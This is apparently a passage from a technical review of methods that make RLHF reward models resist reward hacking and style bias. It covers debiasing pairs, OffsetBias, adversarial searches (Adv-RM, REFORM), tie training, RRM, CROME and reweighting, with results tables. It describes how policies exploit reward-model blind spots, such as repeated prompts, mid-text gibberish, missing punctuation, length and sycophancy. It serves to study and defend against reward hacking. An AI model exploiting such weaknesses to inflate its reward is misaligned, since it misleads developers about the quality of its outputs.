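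He and colleagues mixed the debiasing pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and fine-tuned each reward model for three epochs. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary data alone. RewardHackBench covers five kinds of reward hacking, JudgeBiasBench focuses on bias, and JudgeBench tests general ability to pick the better response. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

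| Reward model | Fine-tuning | RewardHackBench average | Surface | Broken reasoning | Sycophancy | Off-topic | Style | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 68.6 | 53.5 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary | 74.8 | 83.3 | 77.1 | 66.2 | 69.5 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted | 77.8 | 85.9 | 81.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
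| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 47.4 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary | 76.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted | 78.7 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary | 77.6 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted | 78.0 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

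Targeted fine-tuning gave the best RewardHackBench average for all three models, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. For RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data added 6.0 points and the debiasing pairs added another 2.5.

The control data probably included some debiasing pairs. It came from version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, which includes OffsetBias, an earlier set of pairs made to counter biases. More than a third of the OffsetBias pairs have an off-topic rejected response, and the control data helped most on off-topic answers, by 16 points for FsfairX-LLaMA3 and 22 for RM-Mistral-7B. The comparison may therefore understate how much debiasing pairs can help.

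The debiasing pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they beat the control by 5.3 points for FsfairX-LLaMA3 and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. They also helped with sycophancy. Ordinary data lowered every model's sycophancy score, while the debiasing pairs raised it above the original level for FsfairX-LLaMA3 and RM-Mistral-7B, but not for the Skywork model.

RM-Mistral-7B, however, scored 3 points lower than the control on surface features and 1.3 points lower than the original model on JudgeBench. The Skywork model gained almost nothing from the targeted pairs. The reported percentages are consistent with a RewardHackBench test set of 967 items, in which case the Skywork model's advantage over the control would be four items. He and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

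These benchmarks also barely test for overcorrection. They count correct choices, so a reward model that now penalizes polished or decisive answers too much could still score well where those answers are usually wrong. Votes on counterfactual pairs for the six biases would show whether the model has overcorrected.

### OffsetBias, an earlier collection

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had already built 8,504 pairs in which an attractive but faulty response loses. Their main subject was LLM judges. They read cases that the judges had got wrong, guessed at the cause and tested each guess on further examples, which left six types of bias. Apart from length, these were:

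- **Concreteness:** preferring specific details such as citations and figures, even when the claim is wrong.
- **Empty reference:** preferring an invented answer when the user forgot to supply the text, instead of a request for it.
- **Content continuation:** preferring a response that continues the user's text instead of following the instruction.
- **Nested instruction:** preferring an answer to a question inside the user's text, when the instruction was to do something else with it.
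- **Familiar knowledge:** preferring a well-known fact or saying to what the user actually asked for.

In one test of concreteness, the question is whether exercise is good for mental health. GPT-3.5 picked the worse answer, which cites a 2019 study and claims that vigorous exercise can even cure symptoms, over the better one, which simply says that regular exercise can help.

Park and colleagues first told GPT-4 to write a wrong answer with a particular bias, but they found it hard to get wrong answers that were difficult enough to detect. It worked better to ask for an error and let the attractive style come from the strength of the writer. They used two methods:

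1. **Off-topic responses (3,062 pairs).** GPT-4 writes a new instruction that resembles the original but asks for something else, and then answers it. This answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. The chosen response is a correct answer from a weaker model or from an existing data set.
2. **Erroneous responses (5,442 pairs).** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a convincing answer with a specified fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. In the example given to the model, a fluent description of the kookaburra says that it is native to Korea. The chosen response comes from an existing data set.

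The researchers then discarded pairs as too easy if two judge models both ranked them correctly. This filter and the removal of faulty generations together cut the collection by about 60%.

Park and colleagues tested the pairs on the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3. Because fine-tuning a finished reward model directly can make it forget much of what it has learned, they trained a second reward model on the new pairs and about 71,500 of the original ones, then merged its weights with those of FsfairX-LLaMA3. Their own benchmark, EvalBiasBench, has 80 hand-made cases.

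| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| RewardBench: safety | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| EvalBiasBench: length | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| EvalBiasBench: concreteness | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| EvalBiasBench: empty reference | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| EvalBiasBench: content continuation | 91.7% | 100.0% |
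| EvalBiasBench: nested instruction | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| EvalBiasBench: familiar knowledge | 91.7% | 58.3% |

Each type of bias has only 12 to 17 test cases, so the drop for familiar knowledge means the model got 7 of 12 right instead of 11. The gain on hard chat, which has 456 cases, is much too large to be chance. But merging may have contributed to the gain, because the paper reports no merged reward model trained without the new pairs.

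Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they recommend using it only alongside other data. For example, GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected responses and various other models wrote the chosen ones, so a reward model can lower its loss by giving lower scores to text that resembles GPT-4's. They suggest that this may explain part of the improvement.

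The newer method has a version of the same problem. GPT-4o rewrites every rejected response but not the chosen one, so any trace it leaves, such as corrected spelling, is always in the rejected response. This can't explain the drop in skew in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions of each test pair, but it could affect how the reward model scores other text. A simple safeguard would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the chosen responses too, with an instruction to change nothing important.

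OffsetBias did not solve the problem for later reward models. All four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had trained on the Skywork collection that contains it, and they still preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. They might have done worse without it. But OffsetBias mostly trains models to reject wrong answers that look impressive, which doesn't cover pairs where both answers are correct and one is needlessly long. Its list of biases also leaves out vagueness and jargon on its own.

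### Letting a search write the response

A developer who has no list of biases can train a language model to look for responses that the reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It uses the target reward model, r₁, and a second one, r₂. An adversarial policy learns through reinforcement learning to write responses that the first scores highly and the second scores poorly. Its own reward for a response is

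r₁ − λ·r₂ if r₁ is above a threshold, and r₁ − C otherwise

The threshold is the average score that r₁ gives to an ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. Because of the constant C, a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so a low score from the second model mattered far more than a high score from the first.

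The researchers keep a response only if the two models disagree about it by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they do about ordinary responses. Each response they keep becomes the rejected one in a training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the chosen one. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch on the whole set. They then attack the new model in the same way. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

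The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rewarded responses without punctuation.

No one checks the labels in the training pairs, so their accuracy depends on whether disagreement indicates a bad response. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 for adversarial responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so it is a useful signal only when it is extreme. Human annotators confirmed that the adversarial response was worse in all of the sampled pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter model, so about one label in five would be doubtful for the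 latter two models.

The adversarial pairs raised the average RewardBench score only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, with gains on hard chat (61.2% to 64.0%) and reasoning (89.4% to 90.7%) and small losses on chat and safety. Even this gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which training checkpoint to keep. Their main evidence comes from optimizing policies, and in those tests adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse. They suspect that the reward model overfits because adversarial responses are not very diverse. Two rounds also tripled the compute for the whole procedure, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

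Adv-RM searches for responses on which reward models disagree, so it can miss errors that the models share. In one experiment, the two reward models were trained on the same preference data in different orders. If that data favored long answers, both models would favor them, and long answers would not produce the disagreement that the search looks for. Adv-RM is therefore better suited to finding unusual failures specific to one reward model than common biases that come from preference data.

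Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid the second reward model. Their method, REFORM, needs a policy that reliably writes good responses and another that reliably writes bad ones. The first learns from the preference data and the second from the same data with the labels reversed. REFORM then steers each policy towards responses that the reward model gets wrong. To find a good response with a low score, it builds the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It looks at the k tokens that the good policy considers most likely and picks the one that minimizes

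r(x, response so far + token) − α · log π(token)

The second term keeps the text fluent. (The paper has a plus sign in front of α, which would favor unlikely tokens and is probably a misprint.) To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM does the opposite with the bad policy. The scores of partial responses are approximate because the reward model was trained to score complete ones.

REFORM does this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work by Pathmanathan found to be especially influential. That is about 2,100 pairs in HH-RLHF and about 3,800 in PKU BeaverTails, the two data sets tested. REFORM adds a new good response to the training data if it scores below the original rejected response, and a new bad response if it scores above the original chosen one. It then trains the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

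One advantage of this method is that it also finds good responses with low scores. Simpler methods, such as random changes or prompts that name an attribute, found bad responses with high scores but failed to find good ones with low scores. Pairs in which the biased response loses can only lower the reward for a feature. Pairs in which a good but low-scoring response wins might correct a penalty on something harmless, such as the penalty for web addresses in HH-RLHF.

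The labels can again be wrong. Most reward models are right more often than not, so changing a good response to get the lowest score will often make it worse. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to assess how often the new responses kept their intended quality, but trained on the responses without checking each one. They suggest human annotation as an improvement.

To test the corrected models, the researchers padded responses, capitalized harmful phrases, repeated them, and misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for the corrected models than for conventionally trained ones, and the corrected models' accuracy on unchanged test pairs stayed about the same. Padding is the only one of the four changes that resembles the biases in the earlier experiments. The other three mostly test whether a reward model can still recognize harmful content.

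### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What the developer needs | Where the label comes from | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | A named bias and a way to detect it | The original pair | 500–1,000 per bias |
| He and colleagues | A trained explainer and some human labels | The original pair, checked by GPT-4o | 528–811 per reward model |
| Park and colleagues | Types of error, and a strong and a weak writer | The intended error, checked by GPT-4 | 8,504 |
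| Bukharin and colleagues | A second reward model with different errors | Disagreement between reward models | About 1,000 per round |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | A policy that writes good responses and one that writes bad ones | The policy that wrote the response | Variants of up to 5% of the original pairs |

The methods that need the least prior knowledge of the bias produce the least reliable labels. If a rewrite only adds jargon to a response that has already lost a comparison, the new version would probably lose too. A response found by adversarial search has no earlier comparison to support its label, so the label depends on an assumption about the model that wrote or scored the response.

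Developers also need to name the bias to detect overcorrection, because they have to know which feature to test before and after training. Adv-RM and REFORM return responses but don't name the bias in them. Missing punctuation is easy to spot in those responses, but if the feature is subtler, developers may know that the reward model has changed without knowing what it now penalizes.

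## Training pairs that teach the model to ignore a feature

Tie pairs train a reward model to ignore a feature. The two responses in each pair differ in the feature but are equally good, and the label records them as equal. The model fits that label best when it gives both responses the same score, so training discourages both a bonus and a penalty for the feature. By contrast, if the response with the feature loses in every pair, training keeps lowering the score for that feature even after its unearned bonus is gone.

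### The tie loss

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner. For a tie, developers can average the losses for the two possible winners:

tie loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores. The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − ½, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) writes as ½ tanh(Δ/2). It has the same sign as Δ, so the loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals log 2, or 0.69. The minimum can't be zero because even a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of only 50%.

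The thin answer about exercise from the previous section and its rewrite with jargon contain the same information, so a developer can label them as a tie. If the reward model adds a bonus of 1.5 for jargon, the loss on this pair is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 1.70 = 0.95. The table compares the push on the bonus from this tie pair with the push from the earlier debiasing pair, in which the jargon-heavy answer lost to the specific one.

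| Bonus for jargon (b) | Tie loss | Push from the tie pair | Push from the debiasing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.32 downwards | 0.67 downwards |
| 0 | 0.69 | none | 0.31 downwards |
| −1.0 | 0.81 | 0.23 upwards | 0.14 downwards |
| −2.0 | 1.13 | 0.38 upwards | 0.06 downwards |

The tie pair starts with less than half the force, but it stops at zero and would undo a penalty.

Ties also behave differently from debiasing pairs when mixed with ordinary data. Suppose again that ordinary pairs differing only in jargon favor the jargon-heavy version 55% of the time. A reward model trained only on these pairs learns a jargon bonus of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Adding one tie for each ordinary pair halves the bonus to 0.10, and adding nine reduces it to 0.02. More ties bring it closer to zero but never below. One debiasing pair for each ordinary pair lowered the bonus to −0.6, and more would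 lower it further.

A bonus of zero is right only for features that people are indifferent to. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people disliked jargon and usually liked lists, so training on ties would leave jargon scored too high and lists too low. A developer with human votes could replace the two weights of one half in the loss with t and 1 − t, where t is the share of people who prefer the version with the feature. The loss is then lowest when the bonus is log(t/(1 − t)), which matches people's preference. But this requires votes on a named feature, and an advantage of ties is that some methods for making them don't require naming the feature.

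### Changing the irrelevant details

The most direct way to make a tie is to change a feature that should not matter and leave everything else alone. Moya and colleagues, whose theory of spurious weights appeared earlier, call training on such pairs tie training. They pick the winner of each tie by a coin flip, since always picking the same version would create a new bias, and add the pair to the ordinary DPO loss. Over many pairs, the random labels average out to the tie loss above, so the training code needs no change.

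In the hotel test, the ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value but very different irrelevant attributes. When those attributes were correlated with quality, the language model's accuracy was 92.4% when trained with ties and about the same without them. With no correlation, accuracy was 82.9% with ties and 74.0% without, and when the correlation was reversed, it was 86.7% with ties and 64.2% without.

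The improvement is large, but the model had not fully learned to ignore the irrelevant attributes, since a model that ignored them should score about the same in all three tests. Oddly, accuracy was higher when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A remaining preference for the irrelevant attributes would lower accuracy under reversal, and a reversed preference would lower it in the original test, so neither explains all three results. The test sets may have differed in difficulty.

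For the simplified case in which the irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, Moya and colleagues derive how much of the unwanted weight can remain:

remaining share of the weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

In this formula, α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in the irrelevant features within ordinary pairs, and s is the same average within ties. If half of the data are ties and s equals λ, at most half of the weight remains, as in the jargon example. If only a quarter are ties but s is five times λ, at most 37.5% remains. Fewer ties can therefore reduce the weight more if the irrelevant features differ more within them.

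*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* also describes a small neural network trained to score artificial examples. When the irrelevant features pointed to the worse option, the network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change that. Training with ties raised the figure to about 70%. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers decided which features were irrelevant, and the evidence doesn't include a reward-model benchmark.

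### Responses borrowed from other prompts

A developer who can't name the feature can make ties by moving responses to prompts they were not written for. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for robust reward model, base this on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has these parts:

- **X** is the prompt, and **Y₁** and **Y₂** are the two responses.
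- **S** is the contextual signal, which measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. Arrows lead to it from X, Y₁ and Y₂.
- **A** is the artifact, a difference between the responses that has nothing to do with the prompt, such as length or an opening like "Sure, here is the response:". Arrows lead to it from Y₁ and Y₂ only.
- **C** is the preference label. An arrow leads to it from S, and the question is whether another leads to it from A.

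Ordinary preference data isn't always enough to answer that question, because both responses were written for the prompt, and S and A can vary together. In Liu and colleagues' data, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones.

To separate S from A, they shuffle the data set twice, which gives every prompt its own two responses and four borrowed ones. Six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original:

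| Pair | Number per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | As in the original data |
| One of its own and one borrowed | 8 | Its own response wins |
| Two borrowed | 6 | Tie |

For the exercise question, even the thin answer beats a detailed, well-formatted guide to changing a tire, because it addresses the question. The tire guide and a short note on taxes tie, because neither does.

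This rule balances every artifact, including those nobody has identified. Across the new pairs with a winner, each response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts, so its length, format and recurring phrases appear equally often among winning and losing responses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the enlarged data removes the arrow from A to C. That is true of the labels they added, but it is less certain what a network learns from them. The original pairs, with their longer winners, stay in the training data. The added pairs that have a winner are often so easy that relevance alone decides them, so they do little to correct a preference for length. The added ties do train against that preference directly, but only in off-topic responses. A reward model could in principle learn to ignore length in those responses and still reward it in relevant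 ones.

The method also can't correct a bias that depends on the prompt. An answer that criticizes modern art, for example, is sycophantic only when it replies to a user who dislikes modern art. In the causal graph, agreement with the user belongs to S, the part of the signal the method is meant to preserve.

Adding 14 new pairs per prompt would have made a collection of 700,000 pairs 15 times as large. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary model first, ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. A tie was kept if the model gave one side a probability of at least 70%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. The final data set had 2.4 million pairs, which implies that roughly a third of the sampled pairs passed the filter. The ordinary model therefore often had a clear favorite between two irrelevant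 responses or was unsure that a relevant one should win.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it as a pairwise ranking model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Hard chat improved from 51.5% to 65.6% and safety from 78.5% to 83.9%, but reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that artifacts matter less in math and code, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it fell by four points.

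These figures don't show the effect of the ties alone, because the new model trained on more than three times as many pairs, and most of the new pairs had a winner. Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model without ties, but they compare it by the policies trained with it, and leaving out the ties made little difference to those policies.

### Pairs that differ in a real quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs that show the reward model what it should reward. Their method, CROME, starts by having a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then makes two kinds of training pairs:

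1. **Quality pairs.** The language model takes an existing answer and makes it better or worse in one of those qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
2. **Tie pairs.** Two answers, from either the original data or the quality pairs, appear under a new and irrelevant question, with the label "tie".

The second step corrects a weakness in the first. Suppose the language model improves the thin exercise answer by adding facts about the heart. The new answer is more informative but also longer, so a reward model could fit the label by rewarding length. When both answers are paired with a question about changing a tire, the facts about the heart are worthless, but one answer is still longer. Labeling this pair a tie teaches the reward model not to reward length by itself.

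The quality pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss and the tie pairs use the tie loss. The printed formula subtracts the tie loss, which is probably a misprint, because subtracting it would drive the scores apart and the text describes equal scores as the goal. A filter keeps pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train all the models they compared and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for pairwise ranking models built on Gemma-2-9B.

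| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

They repeated the test with two other base models and with Bradley-Terry reward models, which made six comparisons in all. CROME's average was higher than RRM's in every comparison, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. For the Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma-2-9B, the average was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with CROME.

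The experiment is also a partial check on RRM because it uses the same base model with a different data set. It reproduced RRM's gain on hard chat, where a poor answer can look attractive. But there was a small loss on safety, where RRM had gained, and a small gain on reasoning, where RRM had lost. Only the improvement on hard chat seems to hold across data sets.

CROME's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety, where it led by 6 to 12 points in all six comparisons. It did worse than RRM on hard chat in three of the six. This suggests that much of the gain comes from learning to recognize quality, particularly in answers to dangerous requests, and less from ignoring style.

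A test called reWordBench is closer to the question of bias. It changes RewardBench items in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing a response or adding irrelevant text, and measures how much accuracy falls. The original had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators. In a version of the experiment where Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the new answers, they report these averages for both tests, from which the relative loss follows:

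| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| CROME | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20.3% |

RRM accounts for most of the reduction in relative loss, so CROME does better on reWordBench largely because its accuracy is higher to begin with. All three models still lose at least a fifth of their accuracy to changes that should not affect any of their choices.

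The ablations, in which the researchers left out or replaced one part of the method, give better evidence for ties than RRM's do. Srivastava and colleagues trained a version with quality pairs alone and compared it with versions that added different ties. Every version with ties did better. Their alternatives to irrelevant questions were these:

- **Paraphrase:** the language model rewrites an answer in another style, and the two versions tie.
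- **Aligned content:** the language model rewrites the rejected answer so that its content matches the chosen one's but its style stays the same, and the two answers tie.

Pairs with irrelevant questions gave the best result on RewardBench, while pairs with aligned content did best on reWordBench. The aligned pairs are closer to what a reward model normally has to judge, since both answers are relevant and differ only in how they look. But they may be less reliable, because the rewrite has to make a worse answer as good as the better one without changing how it reads.

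### When a tie is not a tie

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may accidentally change an answer's quality. Labelling such a pair as a tie teaches the model to give less credit for quality. For example, a developer might label the specific exercise answer and the thin one as a tie, believing that they differ only in length. This false tie pushes their 0.8-point difference towards zero with a force of σ(0.8) − ½ = 0.19. An ordinary pair with the correct label pushes the other way with a force of 0.31, so the false tie cancels about 60% of it.

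Small errors in matching quality do less damage. Moya and colleagues used near-ties in their neural-network and hotel experiments, and they argue that a slight difference in quality is acceptable if the difference in irrelevant features is much larger. With real answers, though, both differences are hard to measure.

Borrowing responses from other prompts avoids the need for rewriting, and two off-topic answers are nearly always equally useless. The exceptions are generic answers, such as a polite refusal that may suit a second dangerous request as well as the one it was written for. RRM's rule would rank that refusal below a harmful answer written for the second request. This should be rare in a large and varied data set and more common in one devoted to safety.

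A true tie also teaches the reward model nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score, because the gradient of the tie loss is then zero. In their second paper, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, measure the difference between its scores for the two responses in each available tie, and keep the ties with the largest differences. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions and to a first approximation, no other rule based only on score differences reduces the unwanted weight more on average. The filters in RRM and CROME follow a similar logic.

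The experiments support the rule. In a linear model with artificial features, 100 selected ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2%, while 100 random ties raised it to 77.1%. In this test, the irrelevant features carried no information about quality. The researchers included it because a model that had learned to penalize those features would score well when the correlation was reversed but not when it was absent.

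They also tested a language model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They inserted small blue diamonds into the text, usually more in the safe answer, and made each tie by pairing a safe answer with a copy without the diamonds. When the safe answer had fewer diamonds, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. On a version of the hotel test, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

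Selecting the pairs with the largest score differences could backfire outside such controlled tests. In these experiments every tie was true by design, so a large difference could only be a mistake. In a pool of rewritten answers, a large difference may also mean that the rewrite changed the quality and the reward model scored it correctly. Selection would then favor pairs that are wrongly labeled as ties. Reading a sample of the selected pairs would be an easy precaution.

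### Losing useful information

Even true ties can reduce accuracy. In the linear experiment, accuracy on data like the training data fell from 86.0% without ties to 84.2% with all 500. For a neural reward model, it fell from 83.7% to 82.8%. The irrelevant features did not make an option better, but they helped to predict which one was better, and a model that ignores them loses that information. The loss is worth accepting if a policy will later produce the features without the quality they helped to predict.

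Length is harder to handle because longer answers often contain more information. Labeling an answer and a copy padded with repetition as a tie removes credit only for the padding. Labeling two off-topic answers of different lengths as a tie removes credit for all extra length, even when it comes from additional facts. CROME's quality pairs can restore some of the credit for facts if the language model listed completeness among the qualities, while RRM relies on the original pairs to do this.

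Neither RewardBench nor reWordBench would show whether ties have removed too much credit, and reWordBench even counts any sensitivity to the added changes as an error. To check for this, a developer still has to name some features to test, as with Adv-RM and REFORM.

The choice between teaching indifference and teaching a penalty rests mostly on reasoning, because the main experiments in RRM, CROME and the two tie-training papers don't compare the two methods on the same reward model. They compare ties with ordinary training, with each other or with random ties, but not with debiasing pairs, in which a response rewritten to show the bias loses. A fair comparison would use the same feature and the same number of pairs for both methods, and measure the results against human votes. For jargon, which people dislike, debiasing pairs might come closer to those votes. Ties should be safer for a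 feature that people don't care about, since extra training would not turn indifference into dislike.

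## Alternatives to adding pairs: reweighting data, changing the loss, correcting the score

A developer who adds debiasing or tie pairs has to write or borrow responses, check the labels and retrain the reward model. Other methods reuse the existing pairs, change the training loss or correct a finished reward model, and some need no training. New pairs are worth the extra work if they correct biases that the other methods miss, or if they have fewer side effects.

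RM-Bench provides a common test of corrections for length and formatting bias. A bias toward longer, more heavily formatted responses helps a reward model choose the correct response on the Easy split, makes no difference on Normal, and hurts on Hard. Accuracy therefore stays higher on Easy than on Hard if a correction is too weak, and becomes higher on Hard if it is too strong.

### Balancing and curating the data

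The easiest change is to delete pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often. In the Stack data described earlier, the longer response won 59.6% of the time, so a developer would delete 192 of every 1,000 pairs, all of them wins for the longer response.

Whether deleting some of the longer responses' wins helps depends on why they won. Deleting about a third of their wins at random multiplies the odds of a win by 404/596 = 0.68, whatever the quality of the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this lowers the longer response's score by 0.39. If the labelers had given length an undeserved bonus of 0.39, the deletion removes it exactly. If the longer responses won only because they were better, the deletion creates a penalty of 0.39, and the reward model learns to score the shorter of two equally good answers higher. The balanced data set has the same win rates in both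 cases, so the developer can't use them to tell which case applies.

This may partly explain why Bu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Fein and colleagues, found that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and lead to poor downstream performance. Balancing can also correct too little. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, balancing the lengths in RLCD hardly lowered the correlation between reward and length.

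Deleting every pair that contains a format has a similar drawback. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on data filtered this way scored responses almost the same with or without lists, although people usually like lists.

A much more expensive approach is to collect far more data and select it carefully. The developers of Skywork-V2 combined human and machine labor to choose 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, reproduces their RM-Bench results:

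| Reward model | Preference pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, older version | About 77,000 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, larger data set | 40 million | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

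The two Llama versions trained on 77,000 and 26 million pairs share a base model, so the data probably explains most of the 37-point gain on Hard. Accuracy also rose on Easy, which a weaker preference for style could not have caused. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from careful selection and how much from having over 300 times as many pairs. The base model also matters a lot, since Qwen3-8B scored 16 points lower on Hard after training on the same data.

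Curation on this scale still did not remove the biases. In Fein and colleagues' audit, the Skywork-V2 models gave lower scores to verbose and hedged correct answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter version matched the human choice in only 22.9% of the Arena-StyleConflict cases, where people had chosen the shorter response.

### Patterning: giving each pair a weight

Patterning keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues estimate how each training pair affects the reward model's performance on a benchmark, then choose weights that should move that performance in a desired direction. They applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2.

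1. **Train a reward model** on the ordinary data, here 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection.
2. **Choose what to change.** The simplest version uses three numbers, the average Bradley-Terry losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
3. **Sample slightly altered copies of the model.** The sampling procedure adds random noise to ordinary training steps and keeps pulling the weights back towards the trained ones. Wang and colleagues drew 400 copies.
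4. **Measure each pair's influence.** For every training pair, they compare how its loss and the benchmark losses vary across the copies.
5. **Set a target.** They used (2, −1, −2), which means a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard.
6. **Solve for the weights** that should produce this change while departing as little as possible from equal weights.
7. **Train a new reward model** from the original language model on the weighted pairs.

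The quantity in step 4 is the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the specific answer about exercise beats the padded one in a pair, copies of the model that give less credit for length have a lower loss on that pair and tend to have a lower loss on the Hard comparisons too. The covariance is therefore positive, which makes the susceptibility negative, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

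If χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each split and a column for each pair, and d is the target, the weight of pair j is

weight_j = 1 + α(χ⁺d)_j

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which converts the three desired changes into one adjustment per pair, and α sets the strength of the correction. Some weights are negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses and drop the minus sign. The swap only roughly matches the effect of a negative weight. If the original model scored the chosen response 2.0 points higher, the swapped pair would initially push 7.4 times as hard as the original pair with its negative weight.

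The table gives averages over five training runs. One version used the three losses above, and another used 15 losses, one for each split in each of five subject areas.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

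With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The drop on Easy was part of the goal and isn't necessarily harmful, because some of the original model's high score there came from style. Accuracy on Easy is now within 5 points of Normal, but Hard is still more than 12 points below Normal, so the model still gives some credit to the more elaborate response.

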